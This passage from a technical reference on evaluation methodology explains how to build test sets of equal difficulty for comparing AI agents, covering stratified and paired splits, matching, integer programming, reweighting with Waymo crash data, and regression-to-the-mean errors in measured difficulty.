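| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum reasoning | 72.5% | 90.4% | 93.4% | 95.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 31.4% | 50.0% | 68.6% | 78.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 21.3% | 33.3% | 41.5% | 55.8% |

People would solve 50% of a set drawn equally from the "none" and "all three" columns, and also 50% of a set drawn equally from the "one" and "two" columns. From the table, Sol would score about 84% on the first set and 92% on the second, while Gemma would score about 39% and 37%. These figures are rough because each column covers only 43 to 57 puzzles, but an eight-point difference between sets with the same human solve rate would be enough to reverse many comparisons.

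The remedy is to match the whole distribution of the statistic. Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the effect of any remaining difference. If the gap between two agents changes by at most L per unit of difficulty, then replacing one difficulty distribution with another changes the agents' overall gap by at most L times the distance between the distributions.

The same reasoning applies to one agent's expected scores on two matched sets. If the sets are the same size, the evaluator can calculate the distance by sorting each set by difficulty, pairing the tasks in order, and averaging the absolute differences within the pairs. For X and Y the distance is 40 points, even though the means are equal. If an agent's success rate changes by at most one point for each point of human solve rate, its expected scores on two sets with a distance of 2 points differ by at most 2 points.

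The guarantee depends on an agent's success rate changing gradually with the human success rate. Agent A never solves tasks with a human rate below 40% and always solves tasks with a rate above 40%, so no finite L describes the change in its success rate. It would score 0% on a set of tasks with a human rate of 39% and 100% on a set with a rate of 41%.

### Tasks that are hard for people and easy for machines

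Tasks with the same human solve rate can differ in difficulty for machines, even when the full distribution of human solve rates is matched. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 Dutch puzzles that all three people missed. Two of these puzzles may therefore differ greatly in difficulty for Sol, even though both have a human score of zero. Van Noord and Voors examined these puzzles by hand but found no single reason why Sol could solve them.

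Among the puzzles that at least one person solved, Sol's success rate varied only between 90% and 95%, so the human rate hardly predicted which ones it would miss. Mistral 7B solved between 2% and 8% of the puzzles in every column, with no steady trend. The human rate better predicted the results of GPT-4.1, whose overall accuracy of 59.2% was close to the human average of 54%. This suggests that the human solve rate works best for agents of roughly human ability, but evaluators are often interested in agents well above that level.

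Human and machine difficulty overlap. Puzzles with common words as answers were easier for both people and models. *Aligning LLM-Simulated and Human Examinees for Psychometric Calibration* (2026) summarises earlier research in which language models took tests written for people. The models often preserved much of the human order of difficulty, but how much varied widely between subjects and tests. On a national exam in Brazil with 1,031 questions, results from ten models consistently underestimated how hard the questions were for people. A constant error wouldn't affect matching, since it shifts both sets equally. Differences in the order of difficulty are more serious, because they can make one set easier for models but not for people.

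A language model's estimate of how hard people will find a task is not a good substitute for human data. In *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025), models' estimates agreed more with one another than with the difficulty people experienced, and larger models were not reliably better. An evaluator therefore can't treat agreement among models as evidence that their estimates are right.

Whether to match on human or machine data depends on the agents being compared. If both are language models, pass rates from other language models are usually the better choice. If one is a person or a team of people, matching only on machine pass rates is a problem because they may not reflect how hard the episodes are for people.

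### Differential item functioning

Two tasks can be equally difficult overall while one favours a particular kind of agent. Testing specialists call this differential item functioning. An item functions differently for two groups if members with the same overall ability have different chances of success on it depending on their group. A difference in the groups' average ability is not enough.

The usual check compares the groups within bands of similar ability. Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026), in *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, applied it to HarmBench, a collection of harmful requests that a safe language model should refuse. They sorted models into three bands by their estimated overall tendency to refuse, then compared OpenAI's 21 models with Anthropic's 11 on each request within each band. On a few requests, models from the two companies behaved differently despite a similar overall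 tendency to refuse.

Most of these differences disappeared when the researchers matched the models separately for each type of request. HarmBench mixes direct requests, requests inside longer scenarios and requests for copyrighted text. Two models can have the same overall score because one is stricter about copyright and the other about direct requests. A statistical model with a separate scale for each of the three types also predicted unseen responses better than any single scale did. Stewart and colleagues caution that real differences between the companies may remain, and with so few models their check could easily miss some.

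A single difficulty scale may combine several others, so two test sets can match on the combined scale even when one has more of the tasks that favour agents like A.

The Rasch model and its extension with a second number per task can't represent this problem, because both assume that the more capable of two agents has the better chance on every task. *Diagnosing Model–Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM* (Luo, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gives a counterexample from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning questions. Two language models, OpenBuddy and Smaug, differed by only seven correct answers out of 5,761, but OpenBuddy did better on questions about the order of adjectives and Smaug on logical deduction. More adjective questions in A's set would help an agent like OpenBuddy and hurt one like Smaug.

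Matching on the type of task doesn't always solve this. Luo and colleagues also compared two versions of Mistral 7B on 250 questions about humorous changes to names. The versions got 109 and 113 right, but one led by about 30 percentage points when the correct answer was option A, and the other led by about 35 points when it was option C. A researcher looking only at human difficulty would have no reason to balance the answer key. Across four benchmarks, items with the same correct answer clustered more strongly when the researchers scored the option letter than when they scored the option's text, so the scoring method is partly responsible. Agents that write code or use websites don't choose between lettered options, but they may have similar preferences for a programming language or a page layout.

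Luo and colleagues extend the Rasch model to look for such patterns. They give each language model and each question a position on a two-dimensional map, and the chance of success falls as the distance between the two grows. Questions that favour the same models end up close together, so an evaluator can inspect them for a shared property. For example, questions about following directions formed separate groups according to whether the answer was "yes" or "no".

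Translation can also change relative difficulty. *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?* (2026) compares, on a common scale, how difficult questions are for language models in English and in other languages. Averaged over ten languages, 48.3% of the arithmetic problems in the MGSM benchmark differed significantly in difficulty from their English versions. For MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the figure was 31.8% on average and 69% for Swahili. Across both benchmarks, the typical shift changed the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points. Sets that match in English may therefore not match after translation, so an evaluator who builds Swahili sets should measure difficulty in Swahili.

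### Difficulty measured on older agents

Reference agents are usually older than the agents under test and often use different harnesses. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) examines how well past results carry over, using eight benchmarks, 33 harnesses and more than 70 model configurations. The aim was to save money by running new agents on only some of a benchmark's tasks. Ndzomga used earlier agents' results to choose the tasks and to learn how scores on them related to full-benchmark scores, then predicted the full scores of agents left out of this process.

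| Agents left out | Accuracy of predicted scores (R²) | Correlation of predicted and actual rankings |
|---|---|---|
| One agent at a time | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| All agents with one harness | 0.65 | 0.92 |
| Each new agent, predicted from earlier ones | 0.71 | 0.90 |
| A random fifth of the agents | 0.54 | 0.90 |

An R² of 1 means perfect predictions, and 0 means predictions no better than giving every agent the average score. The figures use whichever way of choosing tasks worked best on each benchmark, so they are somewhat optimistic. When the harness was new, predicted scores became much less accurate, but predicted rankings remained accurate. On Online Mind2Web, a test of web browsing, R² fell below zero while the correlation between predicted and actual rankings stayed above 0.90.

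The new harness may not explain the whole drop, because score predictions were even worse when a random fifth of the agents was left out, with no deliberate change of harness. Some of these benchmarks have results for only a few dozen agents or fewer, so the test groups are small and R² is unstable. Most of the benchmarks also have only two harnesses, so leaving one out left only the other to learn from.

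Stable rankings are enough for Ndzomga's purpose, but they offer little support for matched sets. Ndzomga ranked every agent on the same selected tasks, so if the old results made a task look too hard, the mistake affected all the agents and much of it cancelled out in the ranking. In a matched comparison, A and B run different tasks, so errors in the estimated level of difficulty directly affect the measured gap between them.

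For example, suppose the older harnesses could not open images. Their agents solved 30% of the tasks with images, by guessing from the text, and 30% of some harder tasks without images. The evaluator builds two sets of 100 tasks from tasks with this 30% pass rate. By chance, one set has 20 image tasks and the other has 5. A new agent that can open images solves 80% of the image tasks and 30% of the rest. It scores 40% on the first set and 32.5% on the second, although the two sets match on the older agents' pass rate.

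Harnesses seem to change which tasks agents solve. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) analysed nearly 30,000 runs on nine benchmarks. Setting aside overall differences in performance, they estimate an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varies more with the harness than with the model. An agent with a new harness can therefore solve different tasks without scoring much higher overall.

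Hardy and colleagues also estimated how closely two harnesses would agree on the ranking of the same models, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The result was 0.852 on CORE-Bench Hard, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, and 0.151 on Online Mind2Web, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.577. The Online Mind2Web result is compatible with Ndzomga's finding for the same benchmark, because Ndzomga tested whether ranking complete agents on some of the tasks gives the same order as ranking them on all of the tasks, while Hardy and colleagues tested whether the models keep their order when the harness changes.

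Past pass rates are least informative for tasks that every older agent failed. These tasks all have a pass rate of zero, though a stronger agent may find some of them easy. Ndzomga suggests running new agents only on tasks with past pass rates between 30% and 70%, which best reveal differences in ability. The same filter would remove the zeros from matched sets, but it doesn't suit every benchmark. SciCode, a test of scientific programming, had only four of its 65 tasks in that range. Ndzomga also found that the selected tasks became less suitable as agents improved, especially after a large jump in ability.

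An evaluator should therefore remeasure difficulty whenever possible, using recent reference agents with harnesses like those of A and B. The reference agents should not include A or B, because their results would then help decide which tasks count as equally hard.

### When to match on several statistics

The evaluator should begin with the statistic s that best predicts the scores of agents like A and B, and match its whole distribution. Another property t deserves matching if it still changes either agent's expected score among tasks with the same s, and if the sets might contain it in different proportions. For a property that a task either has or lacks, and whose effect is the same at every value of s, the resulting error is

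effect of t on the agent's score at equal s × difference between the sets in the share of tasks with t.

In the image example, the effect is 50 points and the shares differ by 15 percentage points, which gives the error of 7.5 points. If the agents' true difference could be as small as 5 points, the evaluator has to match on images too. If the effect were 4 points, the error would be 0.6 points and the evaluator would not need to match on images.

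The evaluator should estimate these effects from reference agents before A and B run. When A and B are of different kinds, the reference group needs agents of both kinds, and the separate pass rates of the two kinds are often the best pair of statistics to match on. For the original ARC puzzles, the evaluator could match on the human solve rate and on whether brute-force search solves the task.

Evaluators need to check more properties when they can't assign tasks at random from one pool, as when they compare results from an old test and its replacement. But each added property makes exact matches harder to find. Five bands of difficulty, four types of task and two languages make 40 groups, so 200 tasks would leave an average of five per group to split between two agents. Evaluators should add properties in order of how much error they could cause, starting with the largest, and stop when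 the next one could not change the conclusion.

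## Building the matched sets

How an evaluator builds matched sets depends on which episodes they can still choose. If all the tasks are in one pool, the evaluator can decide which agent gets each one. If an old agent's tasks are already settled, the evaluator can only choose similar tasks for the new agent. If both agents' episodes have already happened, as with cars on public roads, the evaluator can only decide how much weight to give each episode.

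### Splitting one pool of tasks

Suppose two agents will each receive four of eight tasks, and the tasks' human solve rates are 90%, 80%, 80%, 70%, 60%, 50%, 40% and 30%. A random split could give one agent the four easiest tasks, with an average solve rate of 80%, and the other the four hardest, with an average of 45%.

To prevent this, the evaluator can sort the tasks into bands of difficulty, or strata, and split each band at random between the agents. If the four easiest tasks form one band and the four hardest another, each agent gets two tasks from each band. This takes almost no extra work, because the evaluator only needs to know roughly how hard each task is. But one agent may still get the easier tasks within both bands.

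Ranking the tasks gives more control. The evaluator lists them in order of difficulty, pairs neighbours (90 with 80, 80 with 70, 60 with 50, and 40 with 30), and flips a coin for each pair to decide which agent gets which task. The difficulty measure must be fine enough to put the tasks in order. Ranking uses only one measure at a time, so an evaluator who also wants to balance task types has to rank and pair within each type.

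| How the evaluator splits the eight tasks | Standard deviation of the gap between the sets' average solve rates | Largest possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 15 points | 35 points |
| At random within two bands | 7.6 points | 15 points |
| At random within pairs of neighbours | 5 points | 10 points |

The evaluator could also skip the coin flips and deal the ranked tasks in the order A, B, B, A, A, B, B, A. Agent A then gets {90, 70, 60, 30} and agent B gets {80, 80, 50, 40}. Both sets average 62.5%.

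Their spreads differ, however. The solve rates in A's set differ from the average by 27.5, 7.5, −2.5 and −32.5 points. The mean of the squares is 468.75, so the standard deviation is 21.7 points. For B's set, it is 17.9 points. An agent that solves exactly the tasks with a human solve rate above 75% would score 25% on A's set and 50% on B's.

Splitting the tasks into {90, 70, 50, 40} and {80, 80, 60, 30} also gives equal averages, and the standard deviations are closer, at 19.2 and 20.5. But the same agent would again score 25% on one set and 50% on the other. The distance between the two difficulty distributions, calculated rank by rank as before, is 10 points for both splits, the lowest possible with these eight tasks. A larger pool would help, because neighbouring tasks would be closer in difficulty. With 200 tasks spread evenly between 30% and 90%, pairing neighbours would reduce the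 distance to about 0.3 points.

If the evaluator deals the tasks in a fixed order, the only choice left to randomise is which agent receives which set. The evaluator should at least flip a coin for that, so that neither agent has an advantage on average. But a single flip can't balance unmeasured properties between the agents, as separate flips for many pairs tend to do. As a compromise, the evaluator can draw random splits until one is balanced enough, which experimenters call rerandomisation. Of the 35 ways to divide these eight tasks in half, four have equal averages, so finding one takes about nine draws on average.

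### The three evaluation sets of ARC-AGI-2

In the first ARC-AGI test, the public evaluation tasks were generally easier than the private ones, which made scores hard to interpret. ARC-AGI-2's designers therefore wanted three equally difficult evaluation sets.

Chollet and colleagues tested candidate tasks on 407 people in 515 sessions. They kept a task only if at least two people solved at least part of it within two attempts. They also compared the tasks by eye and removed overlaps where one program would probably solve two tasks, because an agent trained on a public task might otherwise already be able to solve a similar private one. They then matched the three sets on mean human solve rate, to within one percentage point.

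Measuring human performance is expensive. Participants received at least $115 per session, for a total of more than $59,000 before the $5 bonus for each correct task. Even so, only 2 to 10 people attempted each task in the finished test, so the solve rate for any single task is a rough estimate.

The designers preferentially put new tasks in the private sets and kept already public tasks public, rather than assigning tasks at random. This reduces the risk of contamination, but the sets then differ in the age and origin of their tasks. If the newer tasks are harder for machines but not for people, matching on human solve rates won't correct for the difference.

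Scores from a single system are a limited check on whether two test sets are equally difficult. *Modality-Driven Search with Holistic Trace Judging for ARC-AGI-2* (Land, 2026) describes a solver in which three language models produce up to 29 answers to a task and a judge model picks the best two. The solver scored 76.1% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. With 120 tasks in each set, the 95% margin of error on the difference is about ±11 points, so the 3.2-point gap is compatible with equally difficult sets, but also with either set being considerably harder.

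The solver also worked differently in the two runs, so the two scores belong to different agents in the sense used here. On the public set, some of its models could write a program, run it, look at the result and revise it. The semi-private run used a privacy mode that disabled these tool calls, so the models had to write each program in one go. Many requests to OpenAI's servers also failed during that run.

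Land had also tuned the solver on the public set. Tuning would raise the public score and the loss of tools would lower the semi-private one, so the semi-private tasks might even be slightly easier. Land takes the small gap between the scores as a sign that the solver was not fitted too closely to the public tasks, but this assumes that the two sets are equally difficult. Using the gap to show equal difficulty would mean assuming that the tuning had no effect.

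### Matching tasks from different sources

When each agent's tasks come from a different source, the evaluator can still match the sets by choosing which tasks to keep. In coarsened exact matching, the evaluator divides a task property into bands, counts each source's tasks in every band, and keeps the same number from each source within a band.

Suppose an old test has 50 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard tasks, and its replacement has 20 easy, 30 medium and 50 hard ones. To match them, the evaluator drops 30 easy tasks from the old test and 30 hard tasks from the new one, which leaves 20 easy, 30 medium and 20 hard tasks in each. The evaluator should pick the tasks to drop at random, without looking at the scores. If an old agent is no longer available but its result on each task was recorded, the evaluator can still recalculate its score on the remaining 70 tasks.

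Son, Yi and colleagues (2026) used this method in *RESEARCHMATH-14K* to compare their collection of 14,056 research-level mathematics problems with four others. They measured difficulty by how much two language models wrote when solving the problems. To rule out differences in the length of the problem statements, they matched the collections on statement length in bands of 25 tokens (words or parts of words). This left 86 problems per collection, with a median statement length of 100 tokens in all five.

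Even with problem statements matched for length, one of the models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, wrote an average of 21,439 tokens on the research problems and 7,233 on problems from AIME, a school competition. Son and colleagues matched the lengths so that statement length couldn't explain such a gap. But the result also shows that matching on a poor statistic achieves little, because two sets can have the same distribution of lengths and still differ greatly in difficulty.

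The main drawback of this method is that it discards tasks. AIME had only 90 problems over the three years used, so the matched sets could contain at most 90 each. Discarding tasks can also make the remaining ones less representative of the full collection. The statements in ResearchMath-14K average 1,192 characters, or perhaps 300 tokens, so the 86 matched problems are much shorter than average. A comparison of two agents on those problems might not hold for the whole collection. Narrower bands would make the matches closer but leave even fewer tasks.

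### Removing tasks one at a time

Exact matching in bands wastes many tasks when there are several matching statistics, because few tasks fall into the same band on all of them. Greedy removal only requires the averages to agree. The evaluator starts with more tasks than necessary and repeatedly removes the one whose removal brings the averages of the rest closest to the target.

Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026), in *Continual-ARC*, built a private test set this way. Their benchmark measures whether agents learn from a long stream of ARC puzzles, which it generates from a fixed collection of rules, such as one for moving shapes around a grid. The rules and their solutions are public, so the researchers wanted private rules of the same difficulty to verify submitted agents' results. They built the set in six steps.

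1. Six AI agents running on Claude Opus 5.5 wrote 98 candidate rules, 16 or 17 in each of six families, such as geometry or patterns. Each rule came with one program to generate puzzles and another to solve them.
2. All 98 rules passed automatic checks on 300 generated puzzles each. The researchers then dropped six rules whose solving programs also solved existing public tasks, which left 92.
3. Opus 5.5 at maximum effort tried four puzzles per rule, and the language model GPT-6 Luna tried eight at each of three effort settings. The models saw three examples of the rule and had one attempt. They tried the 50 public tasks in the same way.
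4. The researchers set aside two rules because Opus solved fewer than three of their four puzzles. That left 90 eligible rules.
5. They removed rules one at a time until 50 remained. Each time, they chose the rule whose removal brought the solve rates closest to those on the public tasks across the four model settings, while keeping the six families about equally large.
6. They divided the 50 rules into 25 for the stream, from which agents learn, and 25 held-out rules, which test whether the learning carries over to unfamiliar puzzles.

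Before step 5, GPT-6 Luna's solve rates were 3.7 to 5.6 points higher on the candidates than on the public tasks. After it, the private and public rates were within a point of each other for all four settings in both halves. But the researchers had chosen the rules to produce this agreement, so it isn't independent evidence that the sets are equally difficult.

To get such evidence, they tested two models that had not been used in the selection, GLM-5.3 Flash and Qwen3.5-9B. The table shows each model's solve rate on the private rules minus its solve rate on the public tasks, in percentage points.

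| Model and effort | Used in selection | Stream | Held-out | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna, low | Yes | 0 | +1.0 | +0.5 |
| GPT-6 Luna, medium | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-6 Luna, high | Yes | 0 | +0.5 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, maximum | Yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, medium | No | −6.5 | +6.0 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3.5-9B, medium | No | +0.5 | −6.5 | −3.0 |

The two sets were almost equally hard overall for GLM-5.3 Flash, which solved 26.5% of the private puzzles and 26.8% of the public ones. But it scored 6.5 points lower on the private stream than on the public one, and 6.0 points higher on the private held-out rules than on the public held-out tasks. These mismatches nearly cancel in the total, but they would still distort the benchmark's results, because it reports learning on the stream and performance on unfamiliar puzzles separately.

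Much of this may be due to chance. The public held-out rate is based on only 26 answers, six of them correct, so one more correct answer would have raised it by about four points. The stream rates are based on 200 answers each, and the gap of 6.5 points is about 1.5 times its standard error. The results for Qwen3.5-9B are even less informative, because more than 90% of its replies reached the length limit before it gave an answer.

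The four settings used in the selection also provide less information than their number suggests. Three are GPT-6 Luna at different levels of effort, and the fourth, Opus, solved nearly everything and so hardly distinguished one rule from another. In effect, Lenton and colleagues matched the sets on GPT-6 Luna, and the sets could differ in difficulty for an agent with different strengths. Opus also wrote the candidate rules, which no person has tried. Because it solved 98.5% of both sets, the results can't show whether the rules are easier for it.

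The selection cost about $66 in model fees and the check another $9, far less than testing on people. The researchers later built private sets for two harder versions of the benchmark, for about $660 and $580. These sets show other ways a close match can mislead.

In the first of them, Kimi K3.1 Pro, the model used in the selection, solved 45% of the public stream but only 18% of the public held-out tasks. The researchers picked two groups of 25 private rules with the same solve rates. When Kimi then tried eight new puzzles for each rule, it solved 38% in the easier group and 26% in the harder one. Some rules had evidently ended up in the easier group because Kimi had been lucky on them, and others in the harder group because it had been unlucky. The average over all 50 rules stayed at 32%, so the overall match looked as good as before.

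The other set, made up of small games, had few spare candidates, so the researchers took eight games that Kimi never solved and made them easier by using smaller boards, fewer pieces or shorter first levels. An evaluator can thus change a task instead of removing it, but then has to measure its difficulty again. After selection, Kimi solved 28% of the levels in both the private and the public games. But 15 of the 25 private games use only mouse clicks, compared with 8 of the 25 public ones, and most of the public games combine clicks and keys. The two sets would therefore differ in difficulty for an agent that handles one kind of control better.

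All three sets are matched on how often a model solves a puzzle at first sight, whereas the benchmark measures how much an agent improves with experience. Two rules that are equally hard at first may not be equally easy to learn. Lenton and colleagues rely less on the match by comparing each agent with a copy of itself whose memory they erase before every puzzle. Both copies face the same puzzles, so the comparison is paired.

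### Choosing all the tasks together

Greedy removal never puts back a task it has removed, so it can miss a better set. Suppose the evaluator wants two tasks with an average solve rate of 50%, and the candidates have rates of 20%, 60%, 70% and 80%. Greedy removal drops the 80% task first, because the other three average exactly 50%. The best pair it can then reach is 20% and 70%, which averages 45%, whereas 20% and 80% would have averaged exactly 50%.

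With four tasks, the evaluator can check every pair. But there are about 6 × 10²⁵ ways to choose 50 rules from 90, and greedy removal checks at most 2,820 combinations. Integer programming can search the rest without checking each one. The evaluator writes the requirements as equations and inequalities, and a computer program rules out large groups of combinations that can't beat the best one found so far. The program can often prove that no better choice exists.

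Exam designers use this method, which they call automated test assembly, to produce several versions of a test with the same difficulty and content. The psychometrician Wim van der Linden developed much of its theory. To build sets for two agents, let xᵢ be 1 if task i goes to agent A and 0 if it doesn't, and let yᵢ do the same for agent B. The basic requirements are

- xᵢ + yᵢ ≤ 1 for every task, so that no task goes to both agents;
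- Σxᵢ = Σyᵢ = n, so that each agent gets n tasks;
- for each type of task, the sum of xᵢ over tasks of that type equals the sum of yᵢ.

The evaluator could then ask for equal average difficulty, but equal averages don't guarantee equal scores. A better approach uses pᵢ(θ), the Rasch model's probability that an agent of ability θ solves task i. The evaluator picks several values of θ that cover the likely abilities of A and B and asks the program to make d as small as possible, subject to

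−d ≤ Σpᵢ(θ)xᵢ − Σpᵢ(θ)yᵢ ≤ d at each chosen θ.

The two sums are the numbers of tasks that an agent of ability θ is expected to solve in each set. If the program finds sets of 50 tasks with d = 0.2, the expected scores of an agent at any of these abilities differ between the two sets by at most 0.2/50, or 0.4 percentage points. The evaluator doesn't need to know the agents' abilities exactly, but the guarantee holds only if the Rasch model describes the agents well.

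An evaluator without a fitted model can match the sets on human solve rate. One option is to require the same number of tasks from each band of solve rates. Another is to require equal sums of the solve rates and equal sums of their squares, which gives the sets the same average and standard deviation. These constraints are all linear in xᵢ and yᵢ, as the method requires.

Integer programming takes more work to set up than the other methods, and if the requirements contradict one another, the evaluator has to relax some of them. It is also the method most likely to produce matches that depend on errors in the measured difficulties, because searching for the closest possible match favours combinations that look balanced partly by luck, as happened with Kimi's two groups of rules. The evaluator should therefore measure the chosen tasks again with new runs.

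Minimising d also removes nearly all randomness from the split. To keep some, the evaluator can have the program choose at random among splits with d below a fixed limit, then flip a coin to decide which agent gets which set.

### Reweighting episodes that nobody can choose

If the episodes have already happened, the evaluator can leave them as they are and change how much they count. In the opening example of this reference, agent A solved 80% of easy tasks and 35% of hard ones, and 60% of its tasks were easy, compared with 40% of B's. With B's mix of tasks, A would have scored

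0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 35% = 53%,

which is four points below B's 57%. Reweighting has recovered the true difference between the agents.

Reweighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise. If A ran 100 tasks, each of its 60 easy tasks now counts as two thirds of a task and each of its 40 hard tasks as one and a half. The weighted tasks give about the same precision as (Σw)²/Σw² = 86 equally weighted tasks, where w is the weight of each task. If only 10 of the 100 tasks had been hard, each hard task would count as six, and the precision would be about that of 26 equally weighted tasks. If A had run no hard tasks, reweighting could not estimate how it would do on them.

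Researchers at Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, use this method to compare their cars' crash rates with those of human drivers. Nobody can assign the same trips to both. The taxis go where and when customers want, often downtown and late at night, while people do much of their driving in quieter areas during the day.

Chen, Scanlon and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic Benchmarks*, calculated how often human drivers would crash if they drove in the same places as the taxis. They divided the map into cells of about 1.27 square kilometres. If Waymo drove mₛ miles in cell s, and human drivers there have a crash rate of λₛ per mile, the adjusted human rate is

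Σmₛλₛ / Σmₛ.

In San Francisco, this raised the rate of police-reported crashes by 38%, from 5.86 to 8.08 per million miles. In Maricopa County, which includes Phoenix, the rate rose by 14%. The comparison left out cells without data on human mileage, which contained only about 0.01% of Waymo's miles.

The weights have to change when the cars start driving in different areas. Waymo's first 100,000 driverless miles in San Francisco were mainly in the Sunset, a neighbourhood with relatively few crashes, so the adjustment for that period lowered the human crash rate. When the service expanded into busier areas, the adjustment began to raise the rate. A fixed adjustment would have been wrong for one of the two periods.

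The same method works for time of day. The table gives the figures for San Francisco, with crash rates relative to the human average.

| Time of day | Waymo's miles | Human miles | Relative human crash rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 a.m. to 6 a.m. | 5.6% | 2.8% | 1.31 |
| 6 a.m. to 9 a.m. | 9.0% | 14.9% | 0.66 |
| 9 a.m. to 3:30 p.m. | 15.7% | 37.9% | 0.96 |
| 3:30 p.m. to 6:30 p.m. | 29.2% | 20.4% | 0.99 |
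| 6:30 p.m. to 3 a.m. | 40.5% | 24.1% | 1.25 |

Multiplying Waymo's share of miles by the crash rate in each row and adding the results gives about 1.08. Chen and colleagues, using unrounded figures, report 1.07. This means people who drove at Waymo's hours would crash about 7% more often than average.

This is much smaller than the effect of location, but the last row combines more than eight hours with very different crash rates. In *Do time of day and day of week matter*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues used more detailed traffic data from four areas and found that human crash rates between midnight and 4 a.m. are about two to six times the average. According to Waymo's *Not All Miles are Equal* (2026), these hours account for only 1.5% of human miles, and the share of driving done overnight is about four times as large for the taxis as for people. When Scanlon and colleagues adjusted for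 location, hour and day of the week together, the human crash rate rose by a factor of 1.41 to 1.71, depending on crash severity.

Compared with this adjusted rate, Waymo's cars were in 82% fewer crashes with injuries over 127 million miles. Waymo employees did both studies, and the adjustment favours the company because it raises the human rate. But undoing the adjustment, by dividing the human rate by 1.41 to 1.71, would still leave a reduction of roughly 69% to 75%.

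Reweighting corrects only for what the cells and hours capture. Within a single cell, the taxis may use different streets from other drivers, and Chen and colleagues note that coarse cells can hide part of the difference between the two kinds of driving. They could not use smaller cells because police reports often give imprecise locations and the traffic data leave out many local roads. Waymo's cars also stop operating in heavy fog, heavy rain and blowing sand, while people keep driving. The researchers believe such weather is rare in these cities, but they could not adjust for it because they had no data on how many miles people drive in it.

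The method also requires data on how much each side drove in each place. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) avoids this by comparing the types of crash that driverless cars and people have when they crash. It can therefore include every company that reports its crashes to the US road safety regulator, but it can't show whether driverless cars or people crash less often. Similarly, records of an agent's failures can show which kinds of task account for most of them, but calculating its failure rate requires knowing how many tasks of each kind it attempted.

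## How errors in measured difficulty unbalance the sets

Every way of building matched sets relies on measured difficulty, which contains errors. When the two sets come from different collections of tasks, these errors can make one set consistently harder than the other, even though each measurement is as likely to be too high as too low.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with two piles of coins. One pile holds rigged coins that always land heads, and the other holds fair coins. Someone flips every coin ten times and, to match the rigged coins, picks out the fair coins that landed heads all ten times. A fair coin does this with a probability of 1/1,024, so about ten out of 10,000 fair coins will be picked. Their results so far are identical to those of the rigged coins, but in another ten flips each would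 land heads only five times on average.

This is regression to the mean. Things chosen for their extreme measurements tend to come out closer to their group's average when measured again. Rechecking the original flips can't reveal the mistake, because every chosen coin has a perfect record.

### The same measurement in two different pools

Suppose an old test and a pool of new candidate tasks each contain 1,000 tasks. Each task is either easy, meaning 90% of people can solve it, or hard, meaning half can. Most of the old tasks are easy, and most of the new ones are hard. The evaluator doesn't know which tasks are hard, so ten people try each one.

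| | Old test | New candidates |
|---|---|---|
| Hard tasks | 200 | 800 |
| Hard tasks that exactly eight of the ten people solve | 9 | 35 |
| Easy tasks | 800 | 200 |
| Easy tasks that exactly eight of the ten people solve | 155 | 39 |
| Average true solve rate of the tasks with eight successes | 88% | 71% |

If an evaluator paired old and new tasks with eight successes each, the new tasks would be 17 points harder on average, despite having the same measured difficulty. Nearly half of these new tasks are hard ones on which people did unusually well, whereas the old test had few hard tasks.

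In general, the probability that a task with k successes has a true solve rate of s is proportional to

(share of the pool's tasks with rate s) × (probability of k successes at rate s).

Only the first factor differs between the two pools, so a measured rate of 80% implies a lower true rate in a hard pool than in an easy one, even though the measurement is unbiased for every task.

### How the error depends on the number of raters

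Engstrom and colleagues work out the size of the error in a simple model. Each item has a true rate s, which is the chance that a random person solves it or, for an image, agrees with its label. In the candidate pool, s follows a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. Its density p₀(s) is proportional to s^(α−1)(1−s)^(β−1), and its mean is m = α/(α+β). The target set that the evaluator wants to match follows Beta(α+1, β). This has relatively more items with high rates, and its density is

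p₁(s) = s·p₀(s)/m.

The evaluator asks n raters about each item and sees only the number k who succeed or agree. To match the target's distribution of k, the evaluator accepts each pool item with a probability proportional to r(k), the share of target items with count k divided by the share of pool items with count k.

1. Because p₁ is p₀ multiplied by s/m, r(k) equals the average true rate of pool items with count k, divided by m. For a beta distribution that average is (k+α)/(n+α+β), so r(k) = (k+α)/[m(n+α+β)].
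2. An item with true rate s has an average count of ns. Averaged over the luck of the ratings, its weight is therefore (ns+α)/[m(n+α+β)].
3. Multiplying this weight by p₀(s) gives the distribution of true rates in the matched set. Since s·p₀(s)/m = p₁(s) and α/m = α+β, the result is

[n/(n+α+β)]·p₁(s) + [(α+β)/(n+α+β)]·p₀(s).

The matched set is a mixture of the target and the unfiltered pool. With no raters, it is the same as the pool. It approaches the target as the number of raters n grows, but never reaches it at any finite n.

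For α = β = 2, the pool mean is 50% and the target mean is 60%. With 10 raters, the weight on the target is 10/14, so the matched set's true mean is 50 + (60 − 50) × 10/14 = 57.1%.

| Raters per item | Weight on the target | Measured mean of the matched set | True mean of the matched set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 56% | 60% | 55.6% |
| 10 | 71% | 60% | 57.1% |
| 40 | 91% | 60% | 59.1% |
| 100 | 96% | 60% | 59.6% |

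The measured mean is 60% in every row because the evaluator chose the items to make it so. A formal equivalence test on the same ratings wouldn't detect the shortfall in the true mean. A larger set wouldn't reduce the shortfall, since it depends on the number of raters per item. With 10 raters, a million matched items would still have a true mean of 57.1%.

The error disappears if the pool and the target have the same distribution, and it reverses if the pool is easier than the target. Real solve rates won't follow these curves exactly, but matching on noisy measurements shifts the new set's true difficulty towards that of its pool in the same way.

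### The ImageNet-v2 test set

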